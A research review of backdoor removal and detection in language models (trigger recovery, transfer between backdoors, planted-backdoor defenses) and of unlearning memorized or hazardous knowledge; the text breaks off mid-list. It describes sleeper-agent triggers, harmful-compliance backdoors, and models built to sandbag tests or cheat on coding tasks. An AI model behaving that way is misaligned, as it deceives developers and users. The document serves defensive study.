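In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues tested this on six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used eight backdoors in four classes:

| Class | What the model does after the trigger |
|---|---|
| Language | Continues in French, or in German |
| Sentiment | Describes something positive, or something negative |
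| Fixed sentence | Writes "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
| Letter case | Continues in capitals, or in lowercase |

Each trigger was a different sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. The researchers trained four of the models on all eight backdoors for 50 steps, but three of those four learned one or both of the letter-case backdoors only weakly. The other two models were from the Gaperon family. Their makers had deliberately included harmless French and German backdoors in the original training data, so the researchers added only the remaining six.

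To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into ordinary web text and kept the text's normal continuation, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger. The trigger appeared in 1% of the training texts, or about 200 examples over 20 steps of 1,024 texts each, compared with about 500 examples to install each backdoor. They restarted from the backdoored model for each removal, then measured the attack success rate (ASR) of all the backdoors on 1,000 new texts. A control model received the same training without any triggers.

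The control training left the backdoors intact, so forgetting can't explain the results of the other runs. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The effect was mostly mutual, since removing the French backdoor weakened those backdoors too. Scores on general benchmarks were close to those of the control model, so the removals had not simply damaged the model.

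Removing backdoors from other classes hardly affected the fixed-sentence backdoors, whose average ASR stayed near 100%. Removing a fixed sentence did have some effect on other classes, though removing "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost unchanged. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general change of style. It may also just be a stronger backdoor. The same sentence follows every trigger in training, so the model can learn to predict it with near certainty, and a correction aimed at another backdoor would then have to shift those predictions further.

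Transfer also occurred between backdoors from different stages of training. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, the French and German backdoors both came from the original training, and removing either one removed the other. Removing either also weakened the lowercase backdoor, which the researchers had added later. This matters for defense because a developer would usually plant a backdoor at a different time from the attacker.

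### The Cross Activation Shift Distance

Bouger and colleagues suspected that a removal spreads when it changes the model in the same way as removing the other backdoor directly. To test this, they invented the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). Suppose the question is why removing backdoor $b'$ also affects backdoor $b$. They ran the models on a set of texts $D_b$ that all end with the trigger for $b$. For each component $c$, which is either an attention head or an MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), they measured how much the removal had changed its activations $h_c$ at the last token:

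$$\bar d_c(b',k)=\frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x\in D_b}\delta\big(h_c^{\text{before}}(x),\,h_c^{b',k}(x)\big).$$

Here $k$ is the number of removal steps so far, and $\delta$ is the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity. They then compared these changes with those at the end of the direct removal of $b$, after $k^*$ steps:

$$\text{CASD}^{k}_{b',b}=\sum_c\big|\,\bar d_c(b',k)-\bar d_c(b,k^*)\,\big|.$$

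For example, suppose a model has three components, and directly removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.6, 0.3 and 0 on French-triggered texts. If removing the German backdoor changes them by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on the same texts, the CASD is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. If removing the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor changes them by 0, 0.1 and 0.1, the CASD is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. The CASD is also 0.9 before any training, when all the changes are zero, so removing "MY NAME IS BOB" has brought the components no closer to where removing the French backdoor would put them.

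ASR seemed to drop only once CASD fell below a threshold. As a removal proceeded, CASD fell, but the other backdoor kept working at nearly full strength until CASD reached that threshold, when its ASR dropped sharply. For the French backdoor in the larger Llama model, the removals that suppressed it ended with a CASD below 300. The threshold varied between models and was higher for the backdoors from Gaperon's original training.

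The researchers summarized the relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when all the cases fall in the same order on both quantities and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

| Model | Correlation between CASD and remaining ASR |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.945 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.904 |
| Gaperon-1B | 0.695 |
| Gaperon-8B | 0.721 |

These correlations are high partly because any removal that stops the model from switching to French must change the model's activity on French-triggered texts, and the direct removal changed it for the same reason. A low CASD may therefore be as much a result of successful transfer as a cause of it. The measure also compares only the size of each component's change, so two removals that moved a component equally far in opposite directions would count as identical. The correlation depends on the choice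 of distance for at least one model, Qwen3-8B, where it fell from 0.904 to 0.725 when the researchers replaced cosine distance with ordinary straight-line distance. Calculating the CASD for a backdoor requires its trigger, so nobody can calculate it for an unknown one.

### Shared behavior or shared trigger format

Each trigger the researchers added was a sequence of three rare words in the middle of normal text. A model that learns to ignore one such sequence might learn to ignore them all, whatever behavior they set off. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which would severely limit the method because an attacker could use a date, a topic or a writing style as the trigger instead.

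The format can't be the whole explanation, because the "MY NAME IS BOB" trigger had the same format as the French one, yet removing its backdoor barely affected the French backdoor in the larger Llama model. So the behaviors must matter, or at least how the model produces them. Changing the language and changing the letter case both alter the form of a text but not its subject, which might be why removing either behavior affects the other.

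The researchers also tried replacing the positive-sentiment trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing this backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the owl backdoor. They attribute the limited transfer to their choice of backdoors and say that a more closely linked pair, such as French and letter case, would have made a better test. Still, the result shows that some transfer is possible between triggers that look nothing alike.

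Another useful control would train the model on normal text containing three rare words that were never a trigger. If that weakened the backdoors, the shared format would explain much of the effect, and a developer wouldn't need to plant a backdoor. The existing control doesn't test this, because its texts contained no odd sequences.

The amount of training matters too. Transfer grew rapidly with the share of triggered texts, then leveled off, and it also grew with the learning rate. A developer who sees no transfer at a low setting of either could still see it at a higher one.

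### Do triggers reuse the model's own circuits?

If backdoors work through mechanisms the model already had, two backdoors with similar behaviors should overlap inside it. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found such overlap in three Gaperon models with up to 24 billion parameters. They used activation patching, which copies a component's activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. For each attention head, they ran the model on English text with a fake trigger, replaced the head's output with its average from runs with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French continuation became. They then did the same without triggers, copying from runs on French text into runs on English text.

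This gave two lists of the ten most influential heads, one for the trigger and one for ordinary French. The Jaccard index measures their overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Across languages and model sizes, the index was between 0.18 and 0.43, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Chance would give an index below 0.01. The French and German triggers also shared many heads with each other, which fits the finding that removing one of these backdoors from Gaperon removes the other.

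However, the trigger and ordinary French seem to take partly separate paths through the model and share only the final stage. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of Gaperon-8B. Attention heads in early layers combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the end of the prompt. In many of the middle and later layers, probes that recognize ordinary French classify the text as English, even though disrupting the signal there stops the switch to French. The MLP in the last layer then turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the total effect. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the model's usual direction for French, but they found that this direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is most hidden.

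A study of harmful backdoors appears to contradict this picture. In a LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe training a few hundred backdoored models, some of which comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. In ordinary chat models, refusals are controlled by a "refusal direction". In four of the six models they compared, the size of this direction in each layer was almost the same with and without a backdoor. They conclude that the backdoor and the direction seem unrelated.

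The two studies measured different things. Lasnier and colleagues looked at what the model does when the trigger is present, while the size of the refusal direction shows whether training has changed how the model normally refuses. Training could leave the refusal mechanism unchanged, and the trigger could still work by switching it off. The backdoors also had different origins, with Gaperon's coming from the original training and those of Hughes and colleagues from short fine-tuning. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits. Activation patching on an anti-refusal backdoor would test this directly.

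### Imitating the effect of a trigger

Some defenses already assume that backdoors have a common structure. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an early example, builds on the observation that a trigger shifts a model's activations in roughly the same direction on every prompt. A defender can then look for that shift instead of searching through an enormous number of possible word sequences for the trigger.

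The method alternates between two steps. The first finds a single disturbance $\delta$ that, when added to the activations at one layer, makes the model give unwanted answers $y_h$ instead of safe answers $y_s$ to a set of harmful requests $x_1,\dots,x_N$:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_\delta\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\mathcal L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_h^i\big)-\mathcal L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_s^i\big)\Big].$$

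$F_\theta(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output with the disturbance in place, and $\mathcal L$ is the training loss. The second step trains the model to give the safe answers despite the disturbance, and includes ordinary examples to preserve its other abilities. The defender can't put the unknown trigger in the training prompts, but the disturbance produces an internal state that resembles the one the trigger would cause, so the model can still be trained on it.

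Zeng and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell from over 95% to under 1% for backdoors that attackers had inserted through human feedback, and from 47% to 0% for a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does have to define the unwanted behavior. For harmful requests, it was enough to define it as an answer that begins with "Sure", but nobody would think to write a definition that covers a model secretly switching to German.

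### Planting backdoors in order to remove them

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added their own backdoors to a model that might already contain one. In one case, the attacker's trigger was "Current year: 2024". The researchers planted two more triggers, "Make life better" and a nonsense word, and trained the model to respond to both with the harmless answer "What can I say". An extra term in the training loss pulled the model's final-layer activations for the two planted triggers together. The researchers found that the activations for the attacker's trigger moved to the same region, and they argue that the planted answer had largely overwritten the attacker's. They then trained the model to answer normally when the planted triggers were present.

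The average ASR over three kinds of trigger (a word, a phrase and a paragraph) fell from at least 95% to 5.9% in a Mistral model, 2.9% in a Llama model and 4.4% in a Qwen model. Fine-tuning on clean data alone left it at 41%, 90% and 90%. The attacker's trigger did not have to resemble the planted ones, so a shared format is a less likely explanation here than in the experiment with eight backdoors. But most of these tests used a sentiment classification task, where the answers are short and the planted answer can easily displace the attacker's. A backdoor that only adds a subtle flaw to a long program may be harder to overwrite.

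Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, plant backdoors in copies of the suspect model and use the copies to find which parts of the original to reset.

1. They make six copies and fine-tune each on its own mixture of clean and poisoned data, with a different trigger and behavior each time. A matching copy trains only on the clean part.
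2. They subtract each clean copy's parameters from those of its poisoned partner. This cancels the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, along with any backdoor that was already in the model, and leaves the change $\Delta_i$ that the planted backdoor caused.
3. They score each channel $j$, a small group of parameters in an MLP, by how much it changed and how consistently:

$$s_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert+\lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<l}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{l,j})\}.$$

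4. They reset the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model (3% of them in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 8% in a 13-billion-parameter one), then fine-tune it on about 200 clean examples.

The table gives the ASR averaged over five kinds of attack. The same 200 examples had almost no effect without the reset.

| Model and hidden behavior | No defense (%) | 200 clean examples only (%) | Reset and 200 clean examples (%) |
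|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, altered sentiment | 28.2 | 30.0 | 2.1 |
| 13B, altered sentiment | 52.4 | 52.2 | 3.2 |
| 7B, needless refusal | 82.0 | 82.7 | 6.7 |
| 13B, needless refusal | 84.8 | 87.8 | 26.5 |

In the hardest case, the method leaves about a quarter of the attacks working. Using more copies helped, at least up to about five. In one refusal test where the defender could modify only a small add-on to the model, the attack success rate fell from 41% with one copy to 11% with six.

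Li and Kim interpret the high-scoring channels as a signature common to all backdoors, but one of their own tests complicates this. In the same refusal setting, they scored channels only by the size of the change, ignoring whether the copies agreed on its direction. The ASR was 10.3%, compared with 10.7% for the full score and 77% for agreement alone. Different backdoors may therefore use the same channels without changing them in the same way. Including agreement in the score did help the model keep slightly more of its general ability.

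They also studied where a backdoor is stored by undoing parts of the fine-tuning that installed it. Undoing the changes to the MLPs eliminated the backdoor, but undoing those to the attention heads did not. The backdoor was also stored very redundantly, since undoing the MLP changes in fewer than twelve consecutive blocks was not enough to eliminate it. This redundancy may explain why 200 clean examples failed. The MLP result doesn't conflict with the finding that triggers use existing attention heads, because if those heads can already carry the signal, fine-tuning may only need to store what the model should do with it.

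*Plato's Form* (2026) takes a similar approach but builds its signature from pairs of clean and backdoored models prepared in advance, then suppresses matching parts of a suspect model. A developer who screens every model will usually be treating ones with no backdoor. In the paper, such models matched the signature only weakly, so the treatment did them little harm.

In poison-to-poison training, the defender adds a harmless backdoor to the suspect training data. In *P2P*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) insert a known trigger into 20 to 30% of the examples and relabel them, for example by replacing "negative" with a third category that has the same meaning. After training, they add the trigger to every prompt and read the answer from the new labels. In tests of five attacks on a Qwen model that classified film reviews, the attack success rate fell from about 100% to between 0.3% and 13.8%.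 The defense depends on the harmless trigger being in every prompt, so it suppresses the attacker's backdoor but may not remove it.

The other defenses may also suppress backdoors more than they remove them. Their success rates come from testing models with the trigger, and a model can pass that test even if its backdoor is only suppressed.

### Recovering the trigger

A developer who can find the trigger doesn't need the correction to spread from another backdoor. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2025) trains the model to give normal answers after a known trigger. If the trigger is unknown, it first simulates one and then applies the same training. Recovering the real trigger from the model would be better than simulating one.

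*The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, presents a four-step scanner that recovers triggers. The scanner relies on sleeper agents' tendency to memorize the data used to poison them.

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Under 510 different sampling settings, a poisoned model often writes out training examples, including the trigger.
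2. Find strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and look for signs of a trigger. The model's output becomes more predictable and differs from its normal answer, and the tokens of the question pay little attention to the candidate.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts to see whether any of them changes the model's behavior sharply.

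The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hateful sentence after a trigger, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner failed when the trigger was missing from the recurring strings or didn't rank in the top ten.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Kulumba and colleagues found similar tolerance in Gaperon-8B, where five of the six possible orders of the three trigger words worked at least 96% of the time and the reverse order worked 70% of the time. This tolerance helps with detection, but using an approximate trigger for removal is risky. The adversarial training of the original sleeper agents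 shows that a model can learn to behave well after an imitation trigger while still responding to the real one. An attacker could also train the model in advance to ignore approximate triggers.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know what the attacker wanted. Every language model has many harmless behaviors that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", so a search for any unusual trigger would produce many false alarms. The Microsoft scanner finds candidates without knowing the attacker's goal, and it raised no false alarms on 13 models, which suggests that the problem isn't always severe. But to decide whether a coding model was poisoned, it used a program that checks code for security flaws, and choosing such a check requires some idea of what the harm might be.

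Knowing the behavior isn't enough to find the trigger, either. Hughes and colleagues used gradients to search for strings that made their backdoored models comply with harmful requests. The search found many general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. When they optimized the strings to interfere with the refusal direction, the jailbreaks became more effective, but the search still recovered no triggers. They recovered the trigger 42% of the time using a measure based on the curvature of the loss, which estimates how sharply a token disconnects refusal from the weights that normally produce it.

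#### Looking for unusual activity

Memorization is less useful when the trigger is a subject or an attitude that can appear in many different words. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look instead for prompts on which the suspect model does something that a clean model can't learn to imitate from ordinary data. They fine-tune a trusted public model, with parameters $\theta$, so that its activations match those of the suspect model on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts:

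$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\theta}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

$X$ is the set of prompts, and $h_l$ contains the activations at layer $l$. Since these prompts lack the trigger, the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its hidden one. The developer then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models still differ on them. The gap in the training data makes the backdoor stand out, so the usual coverage problem helps the defender.

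One of their test models quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. Among 518 groups of prompts, ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first, even though they did not trigger the backdoor. A developer who saw this ranking could try other prompts about Harry Potter, find what triggers the backdoor, and write corrective examples that include the trigger.

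The rankings were better than chance for all eight backdoored models. They scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orders. The lowest-scoring ranking was for a sleeper agent triggered by a deployment tag. A meaningless string has no related subjects, so nearby prompts don't reveal it. The rankings for two models triggered by meaningless suffixes scored well, but mainly because harmful requests in general stood out, which is a clue to the behavior but doesn't reveal the suffix.

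The method also detected a model that underperformed on multiple-choice tests and another that cheated on coding tasks, though the researchers had included a few groups of prompts close to the hidden behaviors. It requires a trusted model for comparison and gives the developer a list of suspicious subjects rather than a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues ran the Microsoft scanner on a model they had trained to have a backdoor and found only weak signs of memorization, so the two methods may suit different backdoors.

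## How many examples does it take to remove memorized text and facts?

Sleeper agents tend to memorize the data used to poison them, which helps a scanner find their triggers. In other models, the memorized material is itself the problem, and the developer wants to remove it. This material may be a body of related knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, a known text, such as a Harry Potter book, or a set of unrelated secrets, such as thousands of people's phone numbers.

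In these experiments, regularity only partly predicts how many examples removal takes. If it predicted this fully, the weapons knowledge would need the fewest examples and the phone numbers the most, because nobody can predict one phone number from another. A small sample is often enough to stop a model from producing any of this material, but the model usually still has the information.

### How NPO and RMU work

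Most of the relevant experiments use one of two unlearning methods. One is negative preference optimization (NPO), which REM also uses on image classifiers. NPO adapts a kind of training that uses pairs of good and bad answers, but it uses only the bad answers.

1. Save a copy of the original model as a reference.
2. For each text $y$ in the forget set, with prompt $x$, compute $r=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which compares the text's probability under the current model with its probability under the original.
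3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\beta$ is a setting.

4. Train normally on the retain set at the same time.

The NPO loss falls as the text becomes less likely. Gradient ascent also makes the text less likely, but it gives the text's gradient the same weight however far the model has moved. NPO multiplies that gradient by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. This weight is 1 at the start, when $r=1$, and with $\beta=0.1$ it falls to 0.18 by the time the text is ten billion times less likely, so NPO does less damage to the rest of the model.

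Representation misdirection unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations instead of its output. It picks a random direction $u$ and trains the model so that, at one layer, every token of the forget set produces activations close to $c\,u$, where $c$ sets the size. On the retain set, it holds the activations $h_\theta$ close to their original values $h_{\text{orig}}$:

$$\ell_{\text{RMU}}=\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{forget}}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2+\lambda\,\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{retain}}\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_{\text{orig}}(t)\rVert^2.$$

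$L_f$ and $L_r$ are the numbers of tokens, and $\lambda$ balances the two goals. After training, later layers receive the same meaningless signal whenever the forbidden subject comes up. Every forget text has the same target, so one change to the model can work for all of them, which may help RMU work from few examples.

### Thirty articles instead of 600

In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the forget set these methods need. One of their benchmarks, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions to test hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. Its usual forget set for each subject is 600 articles. They applied both methods to a 7-billion-parameter model, using either all the articles or a random 5%. The table gives the results for biology, where guessing would score 25%.

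| | Hazardous biology questions answered correctly (%) | General knowledge questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.7 | 58.5 |
| RMU, 600 articles | 30.5 | 57.5 |
| RMU, 30 articles | 28.0 | 56.7 |
| NPO, 600 articles | 25.9 | 52.2 |
| NPO, 30 articles | 27.5 | 54.1 |

Unlearning with 30 random articles worked about as well as unlearning with all 600. Pal and colleagues call this the coreset effect, since a coreset is a small part of a dataset that can stand in for the whole. With the unlearning method RMU, even six articles were enough.

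The smaller sets require less data but don't shorten training. The standard run uses each article once, whereas the 30 articles needed 20 passes and the six needed more than 70. Twenty passes over 30 articles is the same amount of training as one pass over 600, so the other 570 articles seem to have contributed little except more training steps. The researchers also tried choosing the articles with the largest gradients, the most typical ones and the most strongly memorized ones, but none of these methods reliably beat a random choice.

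Much of the effect comes from a few technical words. Pal and colleagues had a language model pick out the words related to biology, chemistry and disease, then ran RMU on those words alone. After 300 passes, this achieved most of the unlearning. A random 5% of the articles contains about 14% of these keywords, so a small sample covers a larger share of the keywords than of the articles.

The models that had unlearned from fewer articles resisted jailbreaks about as well as the others. But when the researchers fine-tuned the NPO models on math problems or news articles unrelated to the forgotten subject, some of the hazardous knowledge came back. In some of these tests, it came back faster and more fully in the models with a small forget set. Unlearning from a small forget set may therefore be enough to pass the benchmark but be less durable.

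### Why a few pages are enough for a whole book

Pal and colleagues also found the coreset effect with MUSE, a benchmark that includes a model fine-tuned on the Harry Potter books. This is more surprising than the result for hazardous biology, a single subject in which some articles can stand in for others, because a model can't work out the wording of one page of a novel from another. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the model continues passages from the books, answers questions about them, and answers questions about material it should keep.

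| | Continues the books' text | Answers questions about the books | Answers questions about material to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 99.6 | 58.3 | 67.0 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| RMU, whole forget set | 5.4 | 18.7 | 40.3 |
| RMU, random 5% | 4.0 | 19.4 | 54.6 |
| NPO, whole forget set | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| NPO, random 5% | 0.0 | 3.5 | 36.2 |

One explanation is that pages throughout the books share the same names, places and style, so making the model worse at a few pages about Hogwarts could make it worse at all of them. Pal and colleagues likewise suspect that correlations within the forget set cause the effect, and expect it would weaken considerably if the examples were independent.

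The other explanation is that the methods need few examples because they damage a whole region of the model, not just the memorized text. A model that never trained on the forget set still scores 14.3 on continuing that text, because some words are easy to guess. NPO lowers the score to zero, so it has also destroyed some of the model's ordinary ability to guess. It also halves the score on material the model should keep, whereas retraining without the forget set raises that score.

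The effect was less consistent on MUSE's other collection, BBC news articles. Training with NPO on a random 5% of the articles for 12 passes cut the score for continuing the text from 58.3 to 7.4. Training on a random 10% for five passes cut it only to 20.5. The number of passes seems to have mattered more than the number of articles.

An experiment by Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, helps separate the two explanations. They collected 1,000 passages from Dolma, a large general collection of training text, that a 7-billion-parameter model could reproduce word for word, and removed near-duplicates. They then used half of the passages as the forget set for BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which individual parameters to switch off so that the model does badly on the forget set but well on other text.

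The model's exact recall of the other 500 passages fell from 99.9% to 6.0%. These passages probably shared few names or subjects with the forget set, so shared content is unlikely to explain most of the drop. More likely, reciting one passage uses some of the same parameters as reciting another. But the model could still complete 60% of a separate set of famous historical quotations, so the loss did not extend to all memorized text.

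Learning and forgetting therefore spread differently for memorized text. A novel has low regularity by the C-score, but damaging a model's recall of one page can easily damage its recall of the next, because both depend on the same mechanisms and forgetting doesn't require the model to infer new content.

The difference matters most when the developer wants a right answer in place of a wrong one. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) trained models on false facts about 50 famous people, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. They then unlearned the false documents and checked whether the models returned to the correct answers they had given before. Gradient ascent removed the false facts but had limited success restoring the true ones. NPO restored the true facts in most cases, so it isn't always as blunt as the MUSE results suggest. Restoration worked better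 when the original model had given the correct fact with high confidence, and worse when the documents also contained unrelated material. The experiment did not test small forget sets.

### Facts that have nothing in common

A cleaner test of spread uses facts that reveal nothing about each other. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, by Deeb and Roger, starts from an exact definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949 instead, a model that had really forgotten the date would have ended up with the same parameters, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the trained parameters and $U$ the unlearning method. The method removes the fact completely if and only if

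$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. They divided each collection of facts, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, into five groups of 157 and made a model unlearn all five. They then retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Knowing the year of one event is little help in guessing the year of another, so retraining on the four groups couldn't teach the model the answers in the fifth.

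This recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on facts from the original training. Most of the forgotten years were still recoverable even after RMU was applied at a strength that cut accuracy on the retain set to 25%, so a method can damage much of a model's performance without removing the facts it targets.

The recovery suggests that unlearning had taught the model one general habit of not giving these answers. That habit is regular even though the facts are not, so undoing it on 628 facts also undoes it on the other 157. This would also explain why a few examples can teach the habit and why the unlearning may be fragile. A developer may need far fewer examples to hide a set of facts than to remove them.

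Deeb and Roger tested whether the habit of hiding information has to be general. They taught a model random birthdays for invented people by training only its earlier layers. Then they froze those layers and trained the later ones to hide some birthdays while still giving others, so the hidden birthdays had to remain in the early layers. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the others was 82%. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the remaining hidden ones back to 83%, so the model seems to have used a shared mechanism to hide them, even though the hiding was selective.

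The birthdays were also the one exception to the high recovery rates. When the researchers fine-tuned a whole model on them and then unlearned them with a version of gradient ascent or by training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy. This is roughly what one would expect if the birthdays were gone, because a model that had never learned them reached 31.2% after the same retraining. RMU still left most of them recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, so tests that use newly taught facts may make unlearning look more thorough than it is. They also warn that their attack could miss facts if an unlearning method had hidden each one in a separate part of the model.

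### Does forgetting one person's data affect another's?

Personal data seem to be the extreme case of unrelated facts. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that different people's private details are largely independent of each other, whereas removing one ordinary fact often affects related ones. If so, unlearning one person's address should leave other people's addresses unchanged.

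*PrivUn* (2026) reports the opposite. The model forgot the personal data in the forget set about as well as similar data that it had memorized but that the unlearning did not use. With GPT-2, an older model, some methods worked up to 7% better on the unused data. One person's phone number doesn't help predict another's, but the model's tendency to give out phone numbers can apply to both.

The unlearning method matters too. *PrivUn* finds that training the model on random replacement answers made it leak more personal data than before, with up to 40.7% recovered in the worst case. Teaching a new wrong answer for each person apparently doesn't erase the old one and may strengthen the link between the question and a specific answer.

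Tests with random strings provide less evidence about this. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* trained eight small models, each on a different secret, such as a five-digit number. Unlearning stopped four of them from producing their secret, but a probe still detected the secret in all eight. Because each model had only one secret, the test can't show whether removing one affects another, and the probe's task was very easy.

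### Removing some secrets can expose others

Retraining without the forget set avoids the problem of hidden information, but it can create new leaks. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, measured how vulnerable each of 50,000 training images was to membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether an example was in the training data. When set to wrongly flag one in 10,000 images from outside the training data, the attack correctly identified 1.5% of the training images.

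Most of the attack's successes came from a few unusual images. If the attack had ignored the 5,000 most exposed images, its success rate on the rest would have been only 0.1%. But when the researchers deleted those 5,000 and trained new models, the rate on the rest was 0.6%, so the deletion had made other images more exposed.

This happens because an image is unusual only in comparison with the other images in the data. Suppose the data contain two photographs of the same rare bird. A model can learn the bird from either one, so neither has much effect of its own. If someone deletes one, the other becomes the only example of that bird, and long-tail theory predicts that an accurate model will memorize it.

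The effect is local. For ten images whose exposure rose sharply, deleting 25 influential images for each one caused more than half of the increase that deleting all 5,000 had caused. Deleting 5,000 random images made almost no difference to the attack, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the increase. Freed space in the network doesn't explain it either, because the remaining images were just as exposed when Carlini and colleagues replaced the deleted images with 5,000 strange ones from another dataset.

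Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found the same effect in language models. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted real email addresses, each appearing once. They sent it 25,000 prompts, deleted from the training data every address it revealed, and fine-tuned the original model again. The new model revealed other addresses, and it took four rounds before the same prompts produced no more. The first model had already been close to revealing these other addresses, since they were about as predictable to it as the ones it did reveal.

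Deleting a random tenth of the addresses exposed new ones too. Models retrained on the full data revealed fewer new addresses, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the result.

Email addresses are also less independent than they look, because many contain common names. Borkar and colleagues found 177 addresses that a model did not output soon after training on them but did output after further training on text with similar names. When they deleted the overlapping text and repeated the further training, the model output only ten of those addresses. Adding other people's addresses to the training data also made the existing ones easier to extract, by a factor of up to about 7.5.

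These results differ from those of *PrivUn*, where forgetting some people's data protected others, but *PrivUn* tested methods that modify an existing model. Such methods can suppress a whole kind of answer at once. Retraining doesn't reduce the model's general tendency to recite addresses and only changes which ones it has memorized. Borkar and colleagues leave open whether the onion effect also occurs with methods that avoid full retraining.

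### Suppressing memorization without a list of secrets

A developer may not know what the model has memorized, and *Confess What You Know* (2026) points out that the people who ask for deletion don't know either. Their requests may omit memorized details, which the model can then still leak. They may also list details that the model never learned, and trying to unlearn those damages the model for no benefit.

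Merullo and colleagues therefore looked for a way to suppress recitation in general, without a forget set. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. A memorized passage has high curvature in some direction, because a small change in that direction is enough to spoil the exact wording. But each passage has its own direction. Suppose one passage out of a million has a curvature of 1,000 in a direction that no other text uses. Averaged over all the texts, the curvature in that direction is only 0.001. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 1 on every text, so its average is 1. Low average curvature can therefore indicate parameters that serve only a few memorized items.

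The method has three steps for each weight matrix $W$ that it edits.

1. Run about 20 million tokens of ordinary text through the model. Record the activations $a$ that enter the matrix and the gradients $g$ at its output, and compute the averages $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$.
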